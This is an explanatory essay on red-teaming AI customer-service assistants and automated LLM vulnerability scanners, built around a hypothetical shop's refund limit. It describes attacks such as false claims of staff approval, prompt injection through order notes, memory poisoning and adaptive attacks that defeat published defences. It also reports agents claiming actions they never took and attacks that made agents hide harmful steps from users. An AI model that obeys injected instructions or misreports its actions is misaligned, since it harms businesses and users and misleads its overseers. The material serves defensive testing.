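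The testers also agree on which attacker to imitate. This could be a customer who has a genuine order and can use only the chat window, or an outsider who never talks to the assistant but can place an order and type a note at checkout. The testers can limit their attacks to what that person could do and still read the system prompt and the tool log, which records every request the model sends to its tools. Without that access, they would often have to guess why an attack failed.

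### Ordinary use

The tester starts by behaving like an honest customer. A request for 30 dollars back on a damaged item should succeed, and a request for 180 dollars should make the assistant open a case for the staff. OWASP recommends confirming that controls work under normal conditions, because otherwise a tester can't distinguish a control that fails under attack from one that never worked. If the assistant pays 180 dollars at the first polite request, the shop has a fault that takes no persuasion to trigger.

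*TACT-Bench* (2026) includes this comparison by pairing an honest and a dishonest simulated customer with the same order and return. The honest customer asks for a refund to a gift card already on the account, which the policy allows. The dishonest customer tries to have the value sent in an unauthorised form to an outside email address. A system that refused both would look secure if a tester ran only the dishonest customer.

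Ordinary use also shows the tester how the system is put together. NeuralTrust, a security company that contributed to OWASP's manual, described the draft released for public comment. It says testers may infer the model's family from how it refuses unsafe requests (NeuralTrust, 2026). Testers then map every point where someone can reach or influence the system. For the shop, these points include the chat window, the order notes and the returns policy. The map also shows that only the refund tool moves money.

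### From the written policy to a hypothesis

The tester now needs to guess where the rule might fail, and the policy is a good place to look. The shop's staff can approve refunds above 50 dollars. The assistant can open a case, but it has no tool for reading what the staff decided. If a customer claims that someone has already approved the refund, the assistant can't verify it. The tester hypothesizes that the assistant will sometimes treat a claimed approval as real.

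*PersonaChatBench* (2026) offers some support for starting with exceptions of this kind. In a pilot with one model, the simulated customer's behaviour changed the outcome only when the policy included a route such as escalation to a manager after a refusal. The developers then kept the versions that had such a route, so the final 132 cases can't show whether the pattern holds more widely.

Nakash and colleagues built an attack program that also starts from the policy. It identifies the relevant rules, plans a false account of the situation and lists which true facts to leave out. Against GPT-4o acting as an airline agent, it succeeded in 70.0 per cent of attempts. A simulated customer who made the same forbidden requests without a plan succeeded in 42.5 per cent, and a well-known general-purpose jailbreak in 35.0 per cent. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates are out of date. The comparison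 is still useful because the attack program and the simulated customer could both respond to what the agent wrote, so the difference between 42.5 and 70.0 per cent comes from planning around the policy.

### Reading the replies

The tester asks for the full 180 dollars and mentions an approval. Suppose the assistant answers that it cannot refund that amount without a case number. This is only a partial refusal, because it names a condition under which the assistant might pay. The tester can now find out whether the assistant checks the number or accepts any number the customer supplies. The second is more likely, because the assistant has no tool for reading cases. A flat refusal would have given the tester much less information. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming* describes a "spectrum of compliance", along which testers try to find where the model breaks and under what conditions.

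Inconsistent explanations are also informative. The assistant might first cite the shop's 50-dollar limit and later claim that the payment system blocked the refund. The tester shouldn't treat either explanation as a reliable account of how the model produced its answer, because the model generates explanations in the same way as any other text. But the tester can check the second claim against the tool log. If the log contains no refund request, the payment system blocked nothing and the refusal came from the model alone, so a different conversation might produce a different answer.

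The log sometimes records actions that do not appear in the reply. For example, the assistant may refuse the refund but also look up another customer's order because the tester mentioned its number. This tool call suggests that the lookup tool does not check whose order it is opening. The tester writes this down as a new hypothesis about permissions and tests it separately.

After each reply, the tester revises the attempt, preferably changing one thing at a time to see which change mattered. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, found that people do much of this planning during the attack. They interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023 and asked many of them to demonstrate an attack while explaining their thinking. Interviewees relied heavily on intuition and past experience. Most of the non-professionals spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon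 on one attack. The researchers identified 12 strategies and 35 techniques from the interviews, but many of the techniques no longer worked on the most popular models by publication.

The study describes how skilled enthusiasts worked, many of them for fun. Inie and colleagues deliberately studied manual work and recruited people who were active in online discussions of jailbreaking, so their results can't show whether people outperform programs. Direct observation would be better evidence of professional practice, but it is hard to arrange. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), which is based on 22 interviews, explains that companies often do this work confidentially and that academic projects usually stay confidential until publication.

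### What a single message cannot test

A red-teaming guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) puts attacks with individual prompts before attacks on the entire system. Single messages are quick to try, but OWASP warns that a system's resistance to them does not predict its behavior over a whole session, and a rule that holds on the first turn may fail by the tenth.

Earlier replies stay in the text that the model receives, so if the assistant writes on turn three that a customer deserves an exception, that sentence can influence its reply on turn four. Testers need more than one message to check whether the assistant's earlier concessions affect its later replies, and whether it adds up several small refunds on the same order.

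An unverified Reddit post by a British shop owner describes a gradual escalation of this kind. According to Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount*, the owner wrote that a customer had talked a chatbot into a 25 per cent discount, bargained it up to 80 per cent and placed an order worth more than £8,000. Championat's Russian-language article, *В Великобритании покупатель обманул чат-бота ИИ в магазине и получил скидку 80%*, reports that the conversation lasted about an hour.

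To test indirect prompt injection, the tester places an order with an instruction in the note field, and a colleague then asks the assistant an ordinary question about the order. OWASP recommends sending the document through the system's real intake route and confirming that it reaches the model before judging the model's response. If the shop's software cuts notes off after 40 characters, the assistant may ignore the instruction because the model never received it. Pasting the note into the chat can't replace this test, because it wouldn't reveal this problem and would present the text as coming from the customer.

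Some systems also keep information between conversations. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) tests separately whether outside content can corrupt what such a system has stored and whether corrupted storage leads to harm during a later task. Suppose the shop lets its assistant write comments on customers' records. A tester would first try to get the assistant to write a false approval in a record, then put one there directly and see whether the assistant pays in a new conversation. The two results show the shop whether it needs to protect how the assistant writes comments, how it uses them, or both.

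### Repeating a success and checking the tools

Suppose the assistant finally accepts the claimed approval and writes that 180 dollars is on its way. The tester repeats the attack in new conversations, since something said earlier in the first one may have helped it succeed. The assistant's replies will vary, so the tester's later messages may no longer fit. The tester can send the same messages anyway or follow the same plan in different words. The two methods can give different success rates, so the tester has to state in the report which one was used.

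OWASP asks for an attack's success rate rather than a single pass or fail. That rate depends on the attack as well as the model. One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees described people who regenerate a reply 100 times, get 12 toxic ones and call the model "12% toxic", though another prompt could give a completely different figure.

The tester checks the tool log and the dummy payment account, because the assistant's message about the 180 dollars does not prove that any money moved. If both show a payment of 180 dollars, the assistant has issued an unauthorised refund, and if neither does, it has only promised one. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with language-model agents that had email accounts and could run commands on a computer. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the system contradicted the report.

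An assistant's promise can still cost the business money. In Championat's version of the British story, the discount code did not exist in the shop's system, yet the customer threatened to sue when the owner asked to cancel the order. The owner cancelled it anyway. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay when chatbots invent answers that sound like policy. Whether a particular promise binds the shop is a legal question, so the tester's job is to record exactly what the assistant wrote.

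The tester can also bypass the model and send the refund tool a request for 180 dollars directly, as OWASP recommends for checks on tool calls. The shop's tool issues the refund, which confirms that its code does not enforce the limit.

### Recording and rating the finding

The record of a test should contain the full transcript, the model version, the system prompt, the sampling settings, the tool log and the date. It should also include failed attempts, because they show what the tester covered. Most of Inie and colleagues' interviewees kept no structured records, although many thought they should.

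Confirming that an attack worked requires records of what the system did, because screenshots can be faked. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* describes viral posts claiming that users had got McDonald's support assistant to write program code. A person familiar with the matter said that an internal investigation had found no evidence of this and that the images were believed to be fraudulent. The claim was not absurd, since the same article describes real cases of users bypassing restrictions on Amazon's shopping assistant.

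OWASP rates the consequence by considering how much the system can do on its own, whether the effect persists or spreads to other agents, and whether anyone can undo it. The shop's refund needs no human approval, and the money may be hard to recover. Inie and colleagues observe that a user who needs twenty turns to provoke a toxic reply probably won't be shocked by it, but sensitive information revealed after twenty turns is still a significant risk. The number of turns likewise matters less for the refund than it would for an insult, because a customer may happily spend an hour to gain 130 dollars.

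Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026) summarises OWASP's advice for companies that hire testers. OWASP considers human verification of severe findings a core expectation and warns against vendors who examine the model's output but not its tool calls.

### The written finding and the retest

The right-hand column below shows how the shop might report its finding, using a rate invented for illustration. The left-hand column shows a scanner's report of Heartbleed.

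| | Conventional scanner | Conversational tester |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | CVE-2014-0160 in OpenSSL | Assistant refunds more than 50 dollars when a customer claims staff approval |
| Evidence | Version number, or the server's reply to a test request | Transcript, tool log and payment record |
| Result | Fault reported on this host | Refund paid in 6 of 20 new conversations |
| Where it applies | Every unrepaired copy of the affected versions | The tested model, system prompt and tools |
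| Remedy | Install version 1.0.1g | Change the policy, permissions or training |
| Retest | Scan again | Repeat the attack, then try new ones |

No supplier offers a patch for this fault, so the shop has to choose its own remedy. It could change the policy so that only staff pay refunds above 50 dollars, whatever approval a customer mentions, or change the permissions by putting the limit in the refund tool's code. The model's developer could also train the model to be more suspicious of claimed approvals, which might lower the failure rate but wouldn't guarantee a fix.

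In its 2026 list of the main risks in language-model applications, OWASP favours limits outside the model. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes the project leads' advice to build the system so that "when the model is fooled, and it will be, nothing important breaks". According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, OWASP also advises against relying only on hidden instructions, such as system prompts, to enforce a policy.

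Suppose the shop puts the limit into the code. The tester sends the refund tool another direct request for 180 dollars, which it should now reject. The tester also sends two requests for 30 dollars on the same order to check whether the tool adds them up, and repeats the honest requests from the start of the test, because the repair could also block legitimate refunds. In NeuralTrust's account of the manual, successful attacks then become regression tests, which run again when the system changes.

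These checks cover payments, but the assistant can still promise 180 dollars that the tool will refuse to pay. To test for this, the tester has to repeat the original conversation and then look for new ways to get the promise. If the assistant still makes the promise, that part of the finding stays open.

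## How do scripted scanners for language models work, and how reliable are their verdicts?

A person testing the shop's assistant by hand can get through only so many conversations in a day. A language-model scanner can send thousands of prompts overnight and score the replies without anyone reading them. Judging automatically whether a reply breaks a rule is much harder than sending the prompts, and the accuracy of the scanner's report depends on those judgments.

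### The common design

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) compares four widely used scanners: garak, associated with Nvidia; PyRIT, from Microsoft; CyberSecEval, from Meta; and Giskard, from a company of the same name. All four have the same basic design. The scanner takes stored prompts or has a model write them, sends them to the target and records the replies. A judge labels each reply as a success or failure for the attacker, and the scanner reports the totals.

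Fixed prompts come from a stored collection, which can include prompts a language model wrote before the scan. Generated prompts are written by an attacker model during the scan, but this does not always make the test adaptive. Giskard's attacker model works from a description of the target, so it can write prompts about refunds for a shop's assistant without having seen any of the assistant's replies. PyRIT also offers a multi-turn attack, in which the attacker model chooses each message based on the conversation so far.

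The judge can be a rule that searches the reply for certain words or patterns, called string matching, or a judge model, which is a language model instructed to tell successful attacks from failed ones. String matching takes little compute and always gives the same verdict on the same text. A judge model can consider what a reply means, but it can also misinterpret the reply or its own instructions. A scanner can use either judge with both kinds of prompt.

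These programs change quickly. Rubinlake's *Garak Evaluar*, an assessment of garak for companies, lists version 0.15.0 in May 2026, 0.16.0 in August and 0.17.0 in September. Microsoft's *True/False Scorers* is part of the documentation for PyRIT 0.14.0. Brokman and colleagues tested garak 0.9 and PyRIT 0.2, so the error rates they measured apply to much older versions.

### How garak runs a scan

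Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) introduced garak in *garak*. They modelled the program on Nmap, a network scanner, but garak sends prompts instead of packets.

Garak connects to the target through a "generator", which can be any function that takes in text and returns text. The shop can therefore connect either the bare model or its whole assistant, including the system prompt and filters.

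A probe is a set of prompts, or a program that writes them, aimed at one kind of failure. One probe asks for malware, and another tries to get the model to recommend nonexistent software packages, whose names an attacker could then register. Optional buffs change the prompts before garak sends them. A buff may paraphrase a prompt, lowercase it, encode it, or translate it into another language and back. Detectors judge the model's responses, and a program called the harness matches each probe with suitable detectors.

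By default, garak sends each prompt ten times, according to its package page. It writes every prompt, reply and verdict to a log, and copies the apparently successful attacks to a separate hit log. A summary page then shows how the target did on each probe and, according to garak's *Reporting*, how it compares with other recently tested systems. The comparison can be misleading on its own, because a model may be better than average and still fail often.

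Most of garak's original probes send their prompts in a set order regardless of the target's replies. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that this makes audits brittle and tests little of what people could type, so they added a probe in which an attacker model holds a conversation with the target. The package page still calls this probe a prototype and says it uses a version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and looks only for toxic output. A newer probe attacks an agent's tools and keeps a history of its attempts, but it is off by default.

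Detectors have to be automatic because probes often produce tens of thousands of replies, as garak's *Understanding detectors* points out. One detector searches for stock refusal phrases and counts every reply without one as a successful attack. According to garak's documentation, the phrases come from ChatGPT refusals in a dataset used to train the 2023 Vicuna models. If the shop's assistant turned down a refund with "That's one for my colleagues", the detector would probably report a successful attack.

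Derczynski and colleagues warn that such detectors have the same limits as the signatures of conventional security tools. garak now also has a refusal classifier, trained on about 19,900 synthetic examples, and several detectors that use a judge model.

### Why the verdict is difficult

A better refusal detector would solve only part of the problem, because a refusal and a violation can appear in the same reply. Suppose the assistant writes, "I'm sorry, I can't refund more than 50 dollars, so I've sent you four refunds of 45 dollars instead." A detector that searches for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry, I can't" would pass this reply, even though the customer has received 180 dollars.

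A scanner can just as easily make the opposite mistake. The assistant might write, "Of course, I'd be happy to help you get your 180 dollars back!" and then open a case for the staff, as the shop's rules require. The reply sounds compliant and contains no refusal phrase, but it breaks no rule.

garak has separate judge-model detectors for these two questions. The one called Refusal checks whether the target declined to answer. The one called Jailbreak checks whether the reply contains harmful content that achieves the attacker's goal, and its default instructions class an agreeable "Sure" with nothing harmful after it as safe. The two detectors can therefore give opposite verdicts on the same reply without either making a mistake.

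Neither of them has access to the shop's rules. "I have refunded 180 dollars to your card" is polite, legal and harmless in itself, so a judge following the default Jailbreak instructions would count it as safe. It is a violation only because of this shop's 50-dollar limit. To apply the rule to a smaller payment, the judge also needs the amount already refunded on the order.

Some scanners let the operator supply this information. Strands Agents, a kit for building and testing agents, uses a judge model that reads the whole conversation and any record of tool calls. The judge scores the attack against explicit success criteria, according to Strands Agents' *Scoring attacks*. The shop's criterion could be "the assistant paid, or promised to pay, more than 50 dollars in total on one order". Scores range from 0 to 1, and 0.3 means partial success, where the target leaked something useful but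 did not do what the attacker wanted.

Nvidia's developers are working on a related feature for garak. According to garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)*, an operator can record which behaviours its system should allow, and garak can check how the target behaves before any attack. The behaviours come from a shared list based mainly on the research literature, and that list is unlikely to include one shop's refund limit. In July 2026, the documentation described the feature as experimental and incomplete.

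Even with clear criteria, developers have to choose between a yes-or-no verdict and a graded one. Microsoft (2026) uses both in PyRIT. A true-or-false judge decides whether the attacker reached the objective, and another judge rates how harmful a reply is, usually from 1 to 5.

In a multi-turn attack, a "true" verdict also ends the conversation. If the judge wrongly scores the assistant's friendly opening as a promise, PyRIT reports a false alarm and may also miss a fault, because it never sends the later messages that might have obtained a real promise.

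### Brokman and colleagues' comparison of four scanners

Brokman and colleagues measured how often scanners from late 2024 made such mistakes. They ran about 5,000 prompts against Llama 3, Command-R, GPT-4o and Mistral Small. They labelled 1,045 attacks and replies by hand and compared these labels with the scanners' verdicts.

Both kinds of judge made many mistakes. garak had the largest margin of error, 26 per cent, which Brokman and colleagues say corresponds to a 37 per cent error rate in detecting successful attacks. This was for Command-R, on prompts that test, among other things, whether a model continues a biased text. The margin was larger than the 23 per cent success rate that garak reported there.

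The scanners that relied on judge models, PyRIT and Giskard, ranked as more reliable than the others, with PyRIT first. The ranking needs some caution. One of PyRIT's margins is 0.01 per cent, but Brokman and colleagues labelled only 120 of its single-message attacks, so one wrong verdict would amount to 0.8 per cent. PyRIT's margins for other combinations of attack and model reached 22.7 per cent.

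The hand-labelled set also left out every reply whose outcome was ambiguous or open to interpretation. This made the labels more trustworthy but probably made the judges look better than they would in ordinary use, which includes ambiguous replies such as a shop's AI assistant half-promising a refund.

The examples of wrong verdicts are more useful today than the error rates, because newer software can have the same flaws. One string matcher treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it passed a reply in which the model said it was willing to produce unethical content. Another looked for a name followed by a colon, and when the model wrote the name without the colon, the scanner wrongly recorded a failed attack.

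Judge models failed in other ways. In one attack, the target gave two answers to the same question, a refusal and then detailed help. The judge model detected the help but passed the reply because it treated any refusal as sufficient. In another case, the target properly refused to help with hacking a school's computers. Giskard had used a model to write the test's requirements, and these included a made-up rule that the target must offer users a way to report problems. The judge applied that rule and marked the refusal as a fault. The shop would have to read any generated requirements before trusting verdicts based on them.

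CyberSecEval's judge also passed a reply containing code meant to hide an attacker's servers. The verdict included no explanation, so Brokman and colleagues could not tell why the reply had passed. PyRIT and Giskard request explanations from their judge models, which Brokman and colleagues found useful for tracing mistakes. These explanations may be inaccurate, but reviewers can use them to see which part of a reply to check.

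### Measurements from 2026

*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026), a newer study also from Fujitsu and with some of the same researchers, examines garak 0.13.2. The team ran 25 categories of attack against Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini, and collected about 23,000 replies. They then compared how the same replies were judged by garak's built-in judges, about 82 per cent of which were rules such as string matching, and by a judge model, Grok 4.1, with one general set of instructions.

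The built-in judges and Grok disagreed on more than 5 per cent of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. They assessed exactly the same text, so the disagreement came entirely from the judges.

To estimate which judge was right, Erez and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.2, check the replies in those 22 categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. The built-in judges agreed with it 72 per cent of the time, Grok 89 per cent, GPT-4o 85 per cent, and Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, 82 per cent. A majority vote of the three judge models agreed with it 88 per cent of the time, slightly less than Grok alone.

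The averages hide enormous differences between categories, some of which appear below.

| Attack category | Built-in judge's agreement with GPT-5.2 | Grok's agreement with GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output of strings that antivirus and spam filters recognise | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| Repetition of training text | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| Instructions hidden by encoding | 71.7% | 73.7% |
| Engagement with controversial topics | 51.2% | 59.5% |
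| Requests for malware | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Support for misleading claims | 2.0% | 93.7% |

Agreement was only 2 per cent, so reversing every verdict would have raised it to 98 per cent. The built-in judge evidently applied a different standard from GPT-5.2. According to garak's documentation, a detector for misleading claims counts the attack as successful whenever the reply fails to contradict the claim. A target that cautiously declines to discuss the claim could therefore fail the test, which may explain part of the result.

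On controversial topics, neither judge did much better than chance. Erez and colleagues suggest that when both judges do badly, the definition of success may be ambiguous. The remedy would then be to rewrite or remove the test, because a more capable judge model would still lack a clear definition to apply.

GPT-5.2 is a fallible reference and may make some of the same mistakes as other language models. The first author labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with it on 93 per cent. In 10 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.2 labelled the reply a success and he labelled it a failure. If the 7 per cent error applied to the whole set, and Grok made all the same mistakes while the built-in judges made none of them, Grok would still lead by about 82 per cent to 79. The advantage of judge models is therefore probably real, but it could be much smaller than 17 points. The study also covers only one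 version of one scanner.

Better judging was fairly cheap in this experiment. A scan cost $14 to $15, and replacing all the built-in judges with Grok added $5.25. Replacing only 17 of them gave the best agreement, 89.9 per cent, because string matching did better than Grok in a few categories.

Scanner developers now also test their own judges. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes testing detectors on replies labelled partly by people and partly by language models, though not every detector has a score yet. Microsoft's *Scorer Evaluations* shows users how to compare PyRIT's judges with human labels. For graded verdicts, the comparison includes the average difference between the judge's score and the human score, and how closely the human labellers agree with each other.

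### What judge errors do to a scan report

A judge that looks fairly accurate can still badly distort a scanner's results. Suppose a scanner collects 1,000 replies from the shop's assistant, and 50 of them promise too large a refund. The judge catches 60 per cent of these violations and wrongly flags 4 per cent of the harmless replies.

| | Judge reports a violation | Judge reports none | Total |
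|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Harmless reply | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

The report lists 68 violations, but only 30 are real, and it misses another 20. Harmless replies outnumber real violations 19 to 1, so more than half of the reported violations are false alarms even though the judge flags very few harmless replies.

The judge's accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are correct, is 94.2 per cent. A judge that never reported anything would reach 95 per cent on the same replies. For this reason, Microsoft warns in PyRIT's documentation that accuracy can mislead when one kind of reply is much more common than the other.

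Two other measures show the problem. Precision is the share of reported violations that are real, here 30 out of 68, or 44 per cent. Recall is the share of real violations that the judge reports, here 60 per cent. garak ranks its detectors by the F1 score, which combines the two:

F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall).

The judge in the example scores 0.51, which garak would class as "moderate".

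If the shop knows both error rates, it can correct the total. The true share of violations is

(reported share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate) = (0.068 − 0.04) / (0.60 − 0.04) = 0.05.

This recovers the total of 50 violations in the example but doesn't identify the 20 that were missed. The error rates also have to be measured on replies like the shop's own, and in a real scan chance would add some uncertainty. garak's confidence intervals account for the detector's errors when someone has measured them. Otherwise they assume a perfect detector, so an interval may be narrow only because the scan collected many replies.

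The errors can also make a repair look less effective than it is. Suppose the shop changes its system prompt and the assistant now makes 10 excessive promises in 1,000 replies instead of 50. The same judge would catch 6 of them and raise about 40 false alarms. Reported violations would fall from 68 to about 46, a drop of roughly a third, although the number of excessive promises fell by 80 per cent. Even if the assistant made no excessive promises, the scanner would still report about 40.

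A person can remove the false alarms by reading the 68 flagged replies, which may take an hour or two. Finding all 20 missed violations would mean reading the other 932. A random sample of 100 of those would contain about two violations on average, so the shop could learn that the judge is missing some but would not find most of them.

### Verdicts that a script can give dependably

Some verdicts require little or no interpretation. The testers can add a secret, such as an invented discount code of 20 random characters, to the copy of the shop's system prompt and tell the assistant never to reveal it. A script then searches every reply for the code. If the testers' own messages didn't contain the code, a match shows that it leaked, because the assistant is extremely unlikely to produce it by chance.

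Finding no match is weaker evidence. Like the shop's filter for card numbers, the script misses the text it is searching for if the assistant disguises it, even just by putting a space between the characters.

garak's tests contain similar cases. The built-in judge that agreed with GPT-5.2 on every reply looks for exact strings that security programs recognise. When garak tests whether a model recommends software packages that don't exist, the detector looks up their names in the public registry. This check agreed with GPT-5.2 in 90.3 per cent of cases, good but not perfect, and Grok did somewhat better at 96.3 per cent.

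A record of the assistant's actions is the most useful evidence of whether it broke the shop's refund rule. A short script can read the tool log, add up the refunds on each order and report every total above 50 dollars. Because the script doesn't consider the assistant's wording, it flags the apologetic reply with four refunds of 45 dollars but not the cheerful one where the assistant only opened a case. Its verdict is reliable as long as the log is complete and the refunds it records actually went through, which the testers can confirm in the dummy payment account.

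For its probe against agents, garak instead uses a judge model to determine whether the attack succeeded, based on the agent's reply, the attack and information about the targeted tool. This is convenient when the tester has no access to the log. But *Agents of Chaos* found that agents can report actions they did not take, so a verdict based on an agent's reply is less dependable than one based on the payment record.

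Promises of money still need interpretation because the refund tool doesn't record them. The shop can give a judge model the shop's exact rule, ask it to quote the sentence that contains the promise, and have a person read every reported case. Before relying on the judge, the shop would also need to label a few hundred of the assistant's replies by hand, including ambiguous ones, and measure how many violations the judge misses.

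Finally, some attacks produce no valid verdict because the attacker model refuses to attack or the target crashes. Strands Agents' *Reading the report* gives an example in which three of five attacks succeeded and a sixth was inconclusive. The report leaves the sixth out of the success rate and notes the omission. If the scanner counted it as a failed attack, the shop's assistant would appear to have resisted an attack that it never fully faced.

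## How much does it matter that the tester adapts?

Even with a perfect judge, a scanner reports only on the messages it sent. If none of them gets 180 dollars out of the shop's assistant, the scan finds nothing, even though a message that works may exist. A tester who reads each reply before writing the next message can search for it.

### Fixed lists and feedback

Call the tester's inputs x₁, x₂, … and the target's replies y₁, y₂, …. In a static test, the tester settles the whole list x₁, …, xₙ before seeing any reply. In an adaptive test, each input depends on everything so far:

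xₜ₊₁ = f(x₁, y₁, …, xₜ, yₜ).

The rule f can be a person's judgment or a program. It can also use knowledge of the defence, such as that the shop's filter looks for card numbers. If f ignores both the replies and the defence, the test is static.

Suppose the assistant pays the 180 dollars only if a customer makes four right choices: who they claim to be, what reason they give, which detail they offer as proof and when they ask for the money. With ten options for each choice, there are 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 combinations. A tester who learns nothing from the replies may need 10,000 conversations to find the right combination, and a fixed list of 500 combinations has a 5 per cent chance of including it. If the tester can tell from the replies whether each choice was right, they need at most ten tries per choice, or 40 conversations.

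Adapting saves conversations only if the assistant's replies are informative. A request for a case number, for example, gives the tester a clue. If the assistant gives the same refusal until all four choices are right, the adaptive tester is back to 10,000 conversations. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) write in *The Attacker Moves Second* that their attack program would be reduced to random search if it received only a yes-or-no score. They therefore gave it the target's replies and had a second model rate each failed attempt from 1 to 10.

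Real targets fall somewhere between these extremes, so only experiments can show how much adapting gains.

### Attacks written for one model

In January 2025, NIST published an experiment by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. They used AgentDojo, a public test framework in which an agent works on a legitimate task and reads text containing an attacker's instruction. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, travel booking, Slack messaging and banking. They attacked the October 2024 upgrade of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models that best resisted such attacks.

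The team developed new attacks on a random subset of the workspace tasks. The success rates already mentioned, 11 per cent for the strongest existing attack and 81 per cent for the strongest new one, come from tasks they had held back, so the 81 per cent can't come from tailoring each attack to the task it was tested on. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the particular system.

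People adapted to the model while writing the new attacks, but the attacks were fixed texts by the time the team measured them. A scanner loaded with those texts would have found the weakness too, so a scripted scan can be useful as long as someone keeps writing attacks for the current model. The experiment doesn't isolate the value of feedback, though, because NIST doesn't report how well the same people would have done writing new attacks without seeing the model's responses.

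### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, attacked twelve published defences. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing with fixed attack texts or with general-purpose attack programs not adjusted to the defence.

They used four families of attack, all of which repeat the same loop of proposing inputs, scoring them, keeping the promising ones and revising:

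- Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal calculations to work out which tokens to change.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model on its own successes and failures. It had five rounds per session to improve an input, and 32 sessions for each test case.
- Search programs keep a pool of earlier attempts and have a language model write variations on the better ones.
- Human attackers took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants and 20,000 dollars in prizes.

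The table compares AgentDojo's standard fixed attack with the search program, which could query the target up to 800 times per scenario. The figures are shares of 80 scenarios, except for Protect AI, which was tested on slightly fewer.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
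| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. The next four are filters that try to detect attacks. MELON runs the model a second time with a different request. If the model makes the same tool calls, MELON raises an alarm, because the instruction to make them must have come from the outside text.

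The static test was more misleading in some cases than in others. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it already suggested that Spotlighting achieved little, because the attack rate barely fell from 30 per cent. The larger problem is that ten of the sixteen combinations have a static rate of zero but adaptive rates of 47 to 89 per cent. Someone using the static results to choose a defence for GPT-5 Mini would have had no reason to prefer one row to another.

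The five remaining defences did no better. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2 per cent against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, but the search program reached 96 per cent. Reinforcement learning succeeded in 98 per cent of cases against RPO, a protective system prompt, and in all cases against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which, like MetaSecAlign, rely on training. It also got past Data Sentinel, which plants a secret task to check whether outside text has diverted the model.

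### Where the rates stayed below 90 per cent

Nasr and colleagues summarise their attacks as succeeding more than 90 per cent of the time against most defences. That describes the results on Gemini 2.5 Pro better than those on GPT-5 Mini, where the success rate never exceeded 81 per cent. They believe a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well, but they didn't test this. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so a larger budget would probably have to go towards several independent searches rather than longer ones.

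They also write that prompt-based defences made the system no more robust. Their figures for GPT-5 Mini suggest otherwise, since Spotlighting lowered the adaptive rate from 75 to 47 per cent, though that is still high for an assistant that can spend money.

PIGuard's 71 per cent came with a drop in the share of ordinary tasks Gemini 2.5 Pro completed, from 74 per cent without the filter to 39 per cent with it. A filter that blocks a lot of harmless text will also stop some attacks.

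Tests against MELON provide a rare measurement of how much knowing the defence helps. Against a Llama 3.3 model protected by MELON, the search program reached a success rate of 76 per cent without being told how MELON works. When the researchers described the method to it, the program found texts that led the model to behave differently in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95 per cent.

Adaptive testing also makes the judge's mistakes more serious. A wrong verdict in a static scan affects one reply, but an adaptive program searches for whatever raises its score, including inputs that merely fool the judge. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, their attacker model raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing about the defence. They therefore checked all their attacks by hand.

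*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) later tested three of the same defences, PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. It reports low success rates for static attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0 per cent of the time. The gap is smaller than the one Nasr and colleagues found, but in the same direction.

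### The Gray Swan competition and old lists

A static list usually consists of attacks that worked on earlier models. A competition run by the security company Gray Swan provides good data on how such attacks carry over to other models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. To succeed in most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave this out of its final answer to the user.

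Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are much lower than those Nasr and colleagues reported because they count every failed attempt, including those by beginners. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

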